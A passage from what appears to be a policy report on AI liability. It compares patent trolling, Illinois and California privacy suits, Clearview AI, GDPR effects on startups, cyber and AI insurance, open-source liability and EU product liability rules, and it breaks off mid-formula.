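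Cohen and colleagues also tested whether plaintiffs in other kinds of lawsuit target companies with more cash. In tort cases, such companies were, if anything, slightly less likely to be sued. That is some evidence against Dean Ball's view that injury lawyers simply go after the defendant with the most money, but it is limited because all the companies in the comparison were large enough to pay an ordinary judgment. The comparison can't show whether a lawyer would prefer a frontier lab to a bankrupt startup.

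So patent litigation is a poor guide to how many groundless injury suits AI companies will face, but a better guide to how a suit affects a small company. An investor worried about a $550,000 legal bill is unlikely to care much whether a patent troll or a patient brought the suit.

The state laws also suggest a remedy that a16z does not emphasise, which is to penalise only claims made in bad faith. Vermont's law does this and lets a judge end such claims before discovery. a16z's presumption that the user is responsible would stop good claims as well as bad ones. A bad-faith rule for AI suits would protect a startup from a copied complaint without affecting the woman's case. The rule would need an exception for people without lawyers, who might file a hopeless claim in good faith because a chatbot told them it was strong.

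### AI claims that do resemble patents

Some claims against AI developers have the features that make trolling profitable.

| Claim | Needs a personal injury or financial loss? | Can a firm buy it? | Money without proof of loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent infringement | No | Yes | Yes, at least a reasonable licence fee |
| Copyright infringement, with timely registration | No | Yes, with the copyright | Yes, statutory damages |
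| Personal injury | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Breach of a duty to disclose or label AI | Depends on the statute | Usually no | Only if the statute sets a sum |

E-commerce and software companies were 36% of the defendants that patent trolls added in the last quarter of 2025, according to RPX, which helps companies defend themselves against patent suits. In one case, a subsidiary of the patent firm Dominion Harbor sued over AI systems for creating avatars, characters and assistants. These suits arise under patent law, so none of the liability bills in Congress would make them more or less common.

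Open-weight developers have a particular problem with patents. When they publish code and technical details, a patent owner can search that material for infringement without any discovery. Using a patented invention also counts as infringement, so the owner can sue the businesses that run the model instead of a volunteer developer with no money. Those businesses might then prefer a model from a lab that promises to cover their legal costs.

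An established company could also pass patents to a troll and let it sue a rival. *Patent Privateering* (2025) examines why companies supply trolls with patents, including companies under pressure from competitors. A startup sued this way would find it hard to learn who was behind the suit.

A firm can't buy only the right to sue for copyright infringement, but it can buy the copyrights to a catalogue of old books along with the right to sue over past copying. With 100 registered books, it could claim at least $75,000 in damages from any developer that had downloaded them from a pirate library. If a defence cost $125,000, the developer would save money by settling for less than $200,000. The firm could send the same demand to every developer that had used the library. Unlike a patent owner, it would have to prove copying, and a developer that had bought its books could rely on Judge Alsup's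 ruling.

Legislators could create more claims of this kind by accident. Suppose a state required every chatbot to carry a label saying it is an AI and let any user collect $1,000 if the label was missing. A lawyer could find violations by browsing the web, and a startup with 5,000 users could owe $5 million although nobody had lost anything. A federal court would probably reject the claim for lack of a concrete injury, but a state court might not. Lawyers already bring similar suits over website privacy.

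## Privacy law enforced by private suits and by regulators

Lawyers can bring website privacy suits in large numbers because some American privacy laws provide statutory damages. Europe relies mainly on public regulators to protect personal data. Privacy therefore allows the closest comparison of private suits and regulators on the same subject. The facial recognition company Clearview AI has faced both.

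### Illinois and the price of a fingerprint

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants to collect someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan must first tell that person in writing and get a written release. It must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. These are prior rules, but the people affected enforce them by suing. According to the text on FindLaw, a winner can recover at least $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees.

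The law lets any "aggrieved" person sue. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected companies' argument that this meant only someone who had suffered a loss. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's written release, and the court allowed the suit although nobody had misused the print. The concrete-injury rule in *TransUnion* doesn't bind state courts.

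Employers became frequent defendants because many used fingerprint or hand scanners to record working hours. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a manager at the hamburger chain sued over scans that staff used to access computers and pay records. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. It later settled for about $9.4 million, or a little under $1,000 a worker before legal fees.

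That ruling also exposed small employers to damages they couldn't pay. If 50 workers each scan a finger four times a day for 250 days, the employer commits 50,000 violations a year and could owe $50 million. A judge could award less, but the employer couldn't rely on that when deciding whether to settle. Court records don't list a defendant's size, so it's unclear how many of the employers that workers sued were small.

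The Illinois General Assembly overturned the ruling in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*. Collecting the same person's data repeatedly by the same method now counts as one violation, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The employer with 50 workers would owe $50,000 for collecting the prints and perhaps another $50,000 for passing them to a payroll company. The amendment also accepts an electronic signature as a written release, which makes the law cheaper to obey.

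Federal trial judges had refused to apply the new limit on damages to older suits. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed three of their decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, reasoning that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the duties (Illinois State Bar Association, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026). The law firm Smith Gambrell Russell, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), put the consequences for Illinois employers in the billions of dollars. But Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

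Facebook made the largest payment, $650 million. Illinois users had sued it in 2015 for scanning faces in their photographs to suggest whom to tag. It first offered $550 million, then raised the sum after the judge questioned it. About 1.6 million people received close to $400 each, and their lawyers received $97.5 million.

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The suit was probably one reason, but regulators and campaigners were also criticising the technology.

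### Clearview AI and payment in shares

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to match faces, so a customer with a picture of a stranger can find other pictures of that person and often a name. After the *New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020, people sued it in several states, and a federal panel sent eleven of the cases to a court in Chicago.

The plaintiffs had a strong claim under Illinois law, but the mediator, a retired judge, believed that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, according to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026). If the plaintiffs had won at trial, they might have bankrupted the company and collected almost nothing. Clearview, whose product affected people across the country, is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

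The lawyers therefore accepted a share of Clearview's future value. The class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake if the company went public or someone bought it. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* reports that the lawyers' share was 39.1%, which would be about $20 million. If ten million people had claimed the rest, each would have received about $3 on average.

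All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four people who accepted it. Two other class members objected, with help from the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that victims would profit only if Clearview kept doing what they had sued to stop. A group of state attorneys general also opposed the settlement.

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit overturned the trial judge's approval of the Clearview settlement because nobody had separately represented the people due only one share of the fund. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia five each, and everyone else one. The judges did not object in principle to payment in equity or to a settlement that left Clearview's business alone. The parties can negotiate again, but six years after the first suits the class has received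 no money.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) achieved more with a separate suit in an Illinois state court. The ACLU settled in May 2022 for a permanent order that stopped Clearview from giving private companies access to its database unless Clearview complied with the Illinois law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors. The ACLU wanted a change in conduct, so unlike lawyers working for a share of the payout, it did not need money from a company that had little cash.

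### California's claims against ordinary websites

California passed its wiretapping law in 1967 and in 2015 added a rule on "pen registers", devices that record the numbers a telephone dials but not the conversation. Plaintiffs' lawyers argued that advertising and analytics software on a website does the same when it records a visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Plaintiffs can recover $5,000 per violation, even if the visitor lost nothing. Most federal trial judges in California accepted that this argument could be right, and no California appeals court had published a ruling on it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026).

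The committee's analysis quotes a business coalition, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, which counted about 600 suits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* notes that the figure excludes letters demanding payment and many thousands of arbitrations. The defendants the coalition named included Howdy Plumbing, Sweet E's Bakeshop and the Sacramento Food Bank. A solo lawyer targeted about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento on behalf of another lawyer, who had visited their websites but never been a customer.

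Like patent trolls, these lawyers profit from copied complaints and nuisance settlements. If each of the 40 Sacramento companies paid only $2,000, the lawyer and the client would collect $80,000 for a few hours of browsing and one template. Sidley's *Consumer Class Actions Update* (2026) reports that companies settled the vast majority of pen register claims, and that recipients often suspect AI wrote the demand letters. No website case under the wiretapping or pen register rules had reached a verdict by July 2025 (Mondaq's *CIPA Boondoggle to Continue for at Least Another Year*).

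These counts and anecdotes come largely from businesses and their defense lawyers. But the committee, which took privacy complaints seriously, also called the pen register rule a "poster child for abusive lawsuits".

California's main consumer privacy statute, which officials enforce, covers only businesses that have revenue above $25 million, hold data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get half their revenue from selling data. A bakery below all three thresholds is exempt from that statute but could still owe a website visitor $5,000 under the state's older wiretapping law. Compliance didn't protect larger companies from such suits either. A lawyer from Fisher Phillips, which defends employers, told legislators that the firm had handled about 250 matters in which plaintiffs sued businesses that complied with the newer statute (*Bill to Curb California Wiretapping Lawsuits Makes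 Progress* (2026)).

Senator Anna Caballero's bill, SB 690, originally exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the whole wiretapping law. Privacy and immigrant groups objected that this would protect serious intrusions. In one case, patients alleged that Meta's tracking software on a hospital group's website sent Meta the contents of their visits, including information about doctors and medical conditions. Only officials can enforce the consumer privacy statute, so those patients couldn't have sued under it.

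The committee persuaded Caballero to narrow the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Individuals can no longer sue under the pen register rule over websites and apps, although the attorney general can still enforce it. The change also ends claims in suits that plaintiffs filed during the two years before it takes effect. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that people can still sue over recordings and over software that captures the contents of a communication, and those claims take more evidence to prove. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs were already turning to other legal theories.

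Illinois and California corrected the same mistake in different ways. Illinois cut the damages but still lets workers sue to enforce the law. California ended private suits without cutting the damages, so website visitors must now rely on the state attorney general, who has not yet focused on such cases, according to WilmerHale.

### How Europe's rules affected smaller firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. A company that handles personal data must have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and must let people see, correct and delete their data. The regulation applies to companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

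Economists have tried to measure how much this harmed smaller companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some successes. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers lose 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run. They note that this estimate leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't notice.

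They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) offer a serious rival explanation for the disappearing apps, concluding that Google removed many of them itself. They point out that Google announced in December 2017 that it would start removing outdated apps, its first purge on that scale in ten years. More than 116,000 apps vanished on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the regulation took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before.

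Their criticism weakens the finding about new apps less. Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. The decline began in 2017, perhaps because developers were preparing for the GDPR, or because the app business was slowing in general. The GDPR applies so widely that researchers have no large group of unaffected apps for comparison. The regulation probably reduced the number of new apps, but the 47.2% is best read as an upper estimate.

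Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer suppliers. Three-quarters of that drop happened within two days of the GDPR taking effect, so the regulation almost certainly caused it.

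Websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google and Facebook, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Sites that asked visitors for consent showed the same pattern as sites that didn't, so the websites' choices caused the change. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may think a large supplier offers a better product or carries less legal risk.

By the end of 2018, supplier use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except among advertising suppliers, where use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. Websites had been adding suppliers for years, so even a return to the old level could mean a lasting loss compared with that trend. Weak enforcement may also explain the rebound, because regulators issued few fines in 2018 and none to this industry until the end of 2020.

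The gain in privacy was also small. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2021) found little change in the amount of tracking in Android apps sold in the UK, with Google and Facebook still dominant. In apps, then, small firms may have borne the costs of a rule that did little to restrain its intended targets.

Investors also became more cautious. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after May 2018. European companies made fewer deals and raised less money, and the declines were largest for new companies and those that relied on data. Estimates of the fall vary by version of the analysis. An earlier version by Jia and Wagman found 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, according to a PR Newswire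 release, while AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reported a 36% drop in investment.

The method compares regions, so it overstates the worldwide loss of investment if money that would have gone to Berlin went to Boston instead. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors moved towards companies closer to home, though joint deals with European lead investors made up for part of the decline. A defender of the GDPR could add that some of these companies planned to profit from data in ways the law is meant to discourage, but these figures don't separate them from the rest.

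### Free complaints and slow fines

A person in the EU can complain to the national data protection regulator for free, without a lawyer or proof of loss, and a nonprofit can file on their behalf. The nonprofit noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems, specialises in such complaints and gets much of its money from members and donors.

On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that people don't freely consent if they have to agree or give up the service. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million after complaints from noyb and the French group La Quadrature du Net.

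The cases against Facebook and Instagram took far longer. One national regulator leads each cross-border case, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, which owns both services, that is Ireland. The Irish regulator proposed much smaller fines than other countries' regulators wanted, and they overruled it. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million, more than four and a half years after noyb complained. Four months later it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, in a dispute that Schrems began with a complaint in 2013.

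Regulators had issued 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion by April 2022, according to figures that Janßen and colleagues cite. The average fine was about €1.5 million, but a few large companies owed most of the money, including €225 million owed by WhatsApp, and small defendants received small penalties. The French regulator fined the newspaper site *Le Figaro* €50,000 in 2021 over its use of cookies, the files that websites store in a visitor's browser. In January 2022 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million, also over cookies.

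A regulator can choose the size of a fine, whereas the minimum damages in Illinois are the same for a restaurant as for Facebook. But in a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national privacy regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

People whose rights a company has violated don't receive any of the fine. They can sue for compensation, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that they must show the violation harmed them, even if it caused only minor distress. In *Rosenbach*, the boy with the thumbprint didn't have to show any harm.

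European regulators have had no more success than American class-action lawyers in collecting money from Clearview. After complaints from noyb and other groups, Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €90.5 million, well above the estimated value of the American settlement, but Clearview has not paid them. It has no office in the EU and denies that the regulation applies to it.

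### What each group could expect with AI

Frontier labs resemble the large platforms, which paid the biggest sums under both systems and stayed in business. Facebook's $650 million settlement was less than 1% of its 2020 revenue, and Meta's €1.2 billion fine was about 1% of its 2022 revenue. The GDPR briefly increased the platforms' share of the supplier market. But users can switch between labs more easily than they could leave Facebook, so bad publicity might hurt a lab more.

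Open-weight developers could lose users, as small suppliers did when websites dropped them. If a law makes a hospital responsible for the AI model it uses, the hospital has a reason to choose a lab with a compliance department over a volunteer project that can't sign a contract. Open-weight models have one advantage, since the hospital can run a copy on its own computers and send no patient data to an outside company. That would help under privacy law but not under a rule that required documents about how the developer trained the model.

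Anyone who publishes material for others to build on may expose those users to lawsuits. IBM released a set of annotated face photographs for research in 2019, and Illinois residents then sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois. Microsoft and Amazon could pay for two years of litigation, but a university laboratory or a startup with the same files might have settled.

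Small creators with websites risked being sued in California. An illustrator who sold prints online and used ordinary analytics software could have received the same letter as the bakery. But creators might benefit from the Illinois law, because it covers voiceprints and, unlike copyright law, doesn't require registration to claim fixed sums. An Illinois narrator whose voice an AI company had copied from her recordings could claim at least $1,000 if a court agreed that the company had made a voiceprint.

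Injured users and the groups that represent them can start a case under either system. In Illinois, a lawyer with enough similar clients can force a company to answer in court, and the clients receive some money. In Europe, a person can complain without a lawyer or a class, but can then wait years for a regulator to decide. noyb used the European route in March 2025, when it complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his own children. Holmen might struggle to prove a financial loss in court, but the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate even when errors cause no such loss.

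The results apply best to AI rules that outsiders can check, such as a duty to label a chatbot or to get consent before using a recording. Private plaintiffs who can sue for fixed damages will enforce such duties vigorously, against small firms as well as large ones, unless legislators cap total damages or let businesses correct honest mistakes.

The evidence on apps and suppliers is most relevant to firms that build products on other companies' models, since they are numerous, small and quick to launch or abandon a product. It has little relevance to training frontier models, which few companies could afford even without any rules. The EU's AI Act has since made some allowance for size by setting lower maximum fines for small firms.

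Fixed sums do much less to help people sue over injuries like the kidney damage. If the health chatbot had also sent the woman's question about painkillers to an advertising company, and she lived in California, she might claim $5,000 under the part of the wiretapping law that survived the reform. She would not have to prove any loss, and a lawyer could combine her claim with those of thousands of other users. But her claim over the kidney damage would be no easier to bring.

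## Software liability and the position of open-weight developers

Companies have paid large sums for collecting personal data without permission, but software makers have seldom paid for selling programs that don't work, even though defects are common. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) cites an audit of 1,067 codebases that found high-risk security flaws in 74% of them. Many of the rules that protect software makers also protect AI developers, including those who give their models away.

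### Why software makers have rarely paid

Most software licences provide the program "as is" and limit damages, often to the price the customer paid. Makers of physical goods used to rely on similar terms, until courts refused to enforce them. Dean Ball notes on Hyperdimensional that software companies can still use such terms.

In 2000 Washington's Supreme Court enforced such a licence clause against the construction company M.A. Mortenson, limiting its damages to what it had paid for its bidding software. A bug in the software had made one of Mortenson's bids $1.95 million too low, and the vendor, Timberline, already knew about the bug.

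Without that clause, Mortenson would still have faced the limit on negligence claims for purely financial loss. Most victims of software failures lose money, time or data. Some courts have made exceptions for data breaches, but Choi reports that courts have mostly left software disputes to contract law since the mid-1990s.

Licence terms offer less protection against claims for bodily injury. A licence binds only people who accept it, but a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, as an article on Lawfare explains. Courts are also more suspicious of contract terms that limit damages for physical injury to consumers. A health chatbot's terms of service would therefore be a weaker defence against the woman with the kidney injury than against the man who lost $4,000 to bad tax advice.

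She might still have trouble using product liability, because courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be. More recently, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. A California state judge decided that social media platforms are not, but let the negligence claims continue. Ramakrishnan cites both rulings. A chatbot that gives medical advice resembles both the app and the mushroom guide.

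### What happened with cyber insurance

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when software failures do lead to lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and many of the people notified sued. By 2015 breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal bills, more than they spent on detecting and investigating the breach. Companies bought insurance to cover the cost. The Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would make computers safer by charging careful customers less, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

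Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that this mostly failed because insurers couldn't tell which customers were careful. Insurers rely on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for $5 million of cover, then spends $100,000 on security that halves its risk. If its premium stays the same, much of the benefit goes to the insurer.

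Insurers also lacked good data because companies hid many attacks and attackers changed their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff might obtain it. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

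Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with most AI risks. They make an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. The victim of a cyberattack, by contrast, may never learn that the attacker used AI. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests, though they accept that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards work.

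Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, saying that their worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer can require a precaution that is easy to name even if it can't judge how well a customer uses it. There is less agreement about which precautions to name for AI.

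The cyber evidence shows that insurers did not become effective private regulators, but it is weaker on lawsuits because it does not show how careless companies would have been if nobody could have sued them.

### When insurers might do better

Trout (2025) is more hopeful about insurance for frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, though only under strict conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup in this market. Insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. An insurer reduces harm only if its inspections and policy conditions more than make up for this.

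American Nuclear Insurers seems to make the power plants it insures safer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results. It also has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so a competitor can't take over that cover after the insurer's engineers have made a plant safer.

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more each. They could not use a captive, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm. Trout also opposes letting developers hold enough money in reserve instead, which Weil's insurance duty would allow, because no outsider would then check their work.

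Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they might charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and refuse to offer much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the labs to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Governments would also threaten to make ordinary insurers share the risk if the labs refused. An open-weight developer approaching the frontier might then have to buy cover from an insurer owned by its largest competitors.

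Trout expects much less from a law requiring many companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover each for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims to arrive before studying them closely.

In reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout points out that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it adopts a safeguard. Even a crude premium that rises with company size makes companies pay more for releasing AI more widely. Trout finds that insurers work better under strict liability. Negligence cases usually depend on industry practice, so a monopoly insurer could reduce claims by keeping the industry's standards low.

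### Do insurers cover harm from AI?

At the end of 2025, existing insurance policies mostly covered small harms from AI. According to Trout, brokers expected them to cover most of the AI problems seen so far, including false answers and copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, so an insurer could argue that a claim fell outside the policy, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

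Insurers have begun to change that wording. Trout reports more exclusions for AI and notes that Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, plans to introduce exclusions for generative AI. Startups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are competing to help insurers price the risk and offer dedicated cover, according to a post on the Institute for Law & AI blog by an employee of Trout's company. Catastrophes are largely uninsured, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

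These exclusions affect how much the woman with the kidney injury can collect. If the small firm behind the chatbot has a policy that covers her claim, the insurer may pay her $500,000. If the policy excludes AI, she can collect only what the firm owns, even if she wins in court.

### What open-weight developers can and cannot control

If a lab that sells access to its model over the internet learns that the model approves a dangerous drug combination, it can correct the model for every customer at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or find out who is still using the old one.

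Free software has had this problem for years. In 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a free program written by two unpaid volunteers and built into companies' products around the world. More than two years later, it was still among the 15 flaws that attackers most routinely exploited. Choi also cites an audit in which 14% of codebases contained flaws more than ten years old.

Openness can help a plaintiff gather evidence. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, lists stable, reproducible experiments among the benefits of open models for researchers, and an expert witness could benefit too. The woman's expert could download the model and test it with her question without a court order, whereas a lab that kept its model closed might have replaced it by the time she sued. The expert would still need the chatbot firm's changes and settings to reproduce exactly what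 she saw.

Open-weight developers also differ greatly in what they can pay. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, counts Meta, Google and Alibaba among the companies that release open-weight models. A rule that protected every open release would protect both these companies and students who release models.

### Should free code be exempt?

Many people think it is unfair to sue open-source developers over code they give away for anyone to use and change. Most of these developers aren't paid for the code, could have kept it to themselves, and license it without a warranty. Their code is also widely useful. An audit of 1,067 codebases found open-source code in 96% of them. Some supporters add that publishing code is a form of free speech.

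The economic argument is strongest against strict liability. Suppose a volunteer group publishes a model that saves its users $10 million and causes $100,000 in injuries. The public is better off, but the group would owe $100,000 and has no income to pay it. The group would do better to keep the model private, while a company selling the same model could recover the cost from its customers.

This view has had broad support. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but not the open-source developers whose components they use. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article in favour of extending liability to open-source developers.

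Choi (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that exempting open models would revive charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from liability for the harm they caused. Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under traditional American tort law, giving food away did not excuse a donor who had been careless with it. Legislatures later gave donors some protection, but not complete immunity. Under a 1996 federal law, for example, someone who gives apparently wholesome food to a charity is still liable for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness.

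Choi would make code donors liable only for gross negligence or for professional negligence, which means falling below the standard of a competent professional. Sites that host code, such as GitHub, would have duties to make that code easier to trace. Researchers who publish code mainly to communicate ideas would be exempt. Choi extends the reasoning to open-weight models.

The volunteer group would then owe nothing for an ordinary mistake. But a gross negligence rule could also reward ignorance, which Ramakrishnan sees as a problem with liability generally. A group that tested its model, found that it gave dangerous advice and published it anyway would look reckless, while a group that never tested might look merely careless. A professional standard would deal with this better, provided that competent developers do test. Under either standard, a volunteer might need a lawyer just to show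 that the mistake was an ordinary one.

The case of XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool on hundreds of millions of computers, poses problems for both sides' arguments. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Strangers pressed Collin to share control with a contributor who had spent about two years earning trust, and in February 2024 that contributor hid a back door in an update. Another volunteer noticed it before it spread widely. Choi uses the case to show how dangerous neglected free code can be. But the threat of a lawsuit would have given Collin, who had no security staff, more reason to quit than to check contributors' identities.

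Atkinson is stricter than Choi. He would hold open generative AI to the same standards as closed models, with a narrow safe harbour only for genuine non-commercial research, because he sees little evidence that open models do society more good than closed ones. This is a fair objection to a blanket exemption, but it doesn't show that volunteers could survive the lawsuits that Meta could.

### Why product liability may not reach a free release

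Under the usual American rule, product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products commercially. In Ramakrishnan's example, a teenager downloads an open model that its developer failed to test properly, and the model encourages the teenager to self-harm. If the developer published the model without a commercial motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. If the developer published it to increase demand for something else it sells, a court might treat the release as commercial, but the law is unclear.

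Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that this could make the wrong people liable. Product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who built a small public app on a freely released model could be liable for the model's defects despite having no part in training it.

The teenager's family could still sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that its carelessness caused the injury, which may be difficult when other people have changed the model. Weil prefers strict liability partly because, under negligence, a plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If a company fails to warn customers about a danger, for example,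 some courts presume that the customers would have followed a warning.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product and prevents companies from using their terms of service to avoid liability under the directive. If the woman with the kidney injury lived in France and had used a chatbot marketed after that date, she would have to prove that it was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone had been careless.

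She would also get help with evidence. Once she had presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and she showed that the defect or causal link was likely. This access to evidence is narrower than American discovery but much broader than many European claimants had before.

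The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the man with the tax penalty couldn't claim under it.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied without a commercial purpose. According to a recital that Choi quotes, the aim is "not to hamper innovation or research". But a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects. The chatbot firm would therefore have to compensate the woman even if the fault lay in a model that volunteers had published. The volunteers could still face a negligence claim under national law. Courts will have to decide how to treat a large company that gives a model away to support the rest of its business.

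In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who must prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press. Someone who loses money because of a careless AI developer must therefore rely on ordinary national law.

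### How an exemption affects what developers release

The EU's AI Act, which imposes prior rules on AI, also favours open-source models by exempting their developers from some documentation duties. The exemption does not apply if the developer charges for the model or if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine how such exemptions affect developers' choices. In their model, a developer chooses how open to make a model, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). A second firm adapts the model for a particular use. A regulator sets a threshold of openness, and developers below it pay a compliance cost. The developer's payoff is

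[εω + δ(1 − ω)] × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p.

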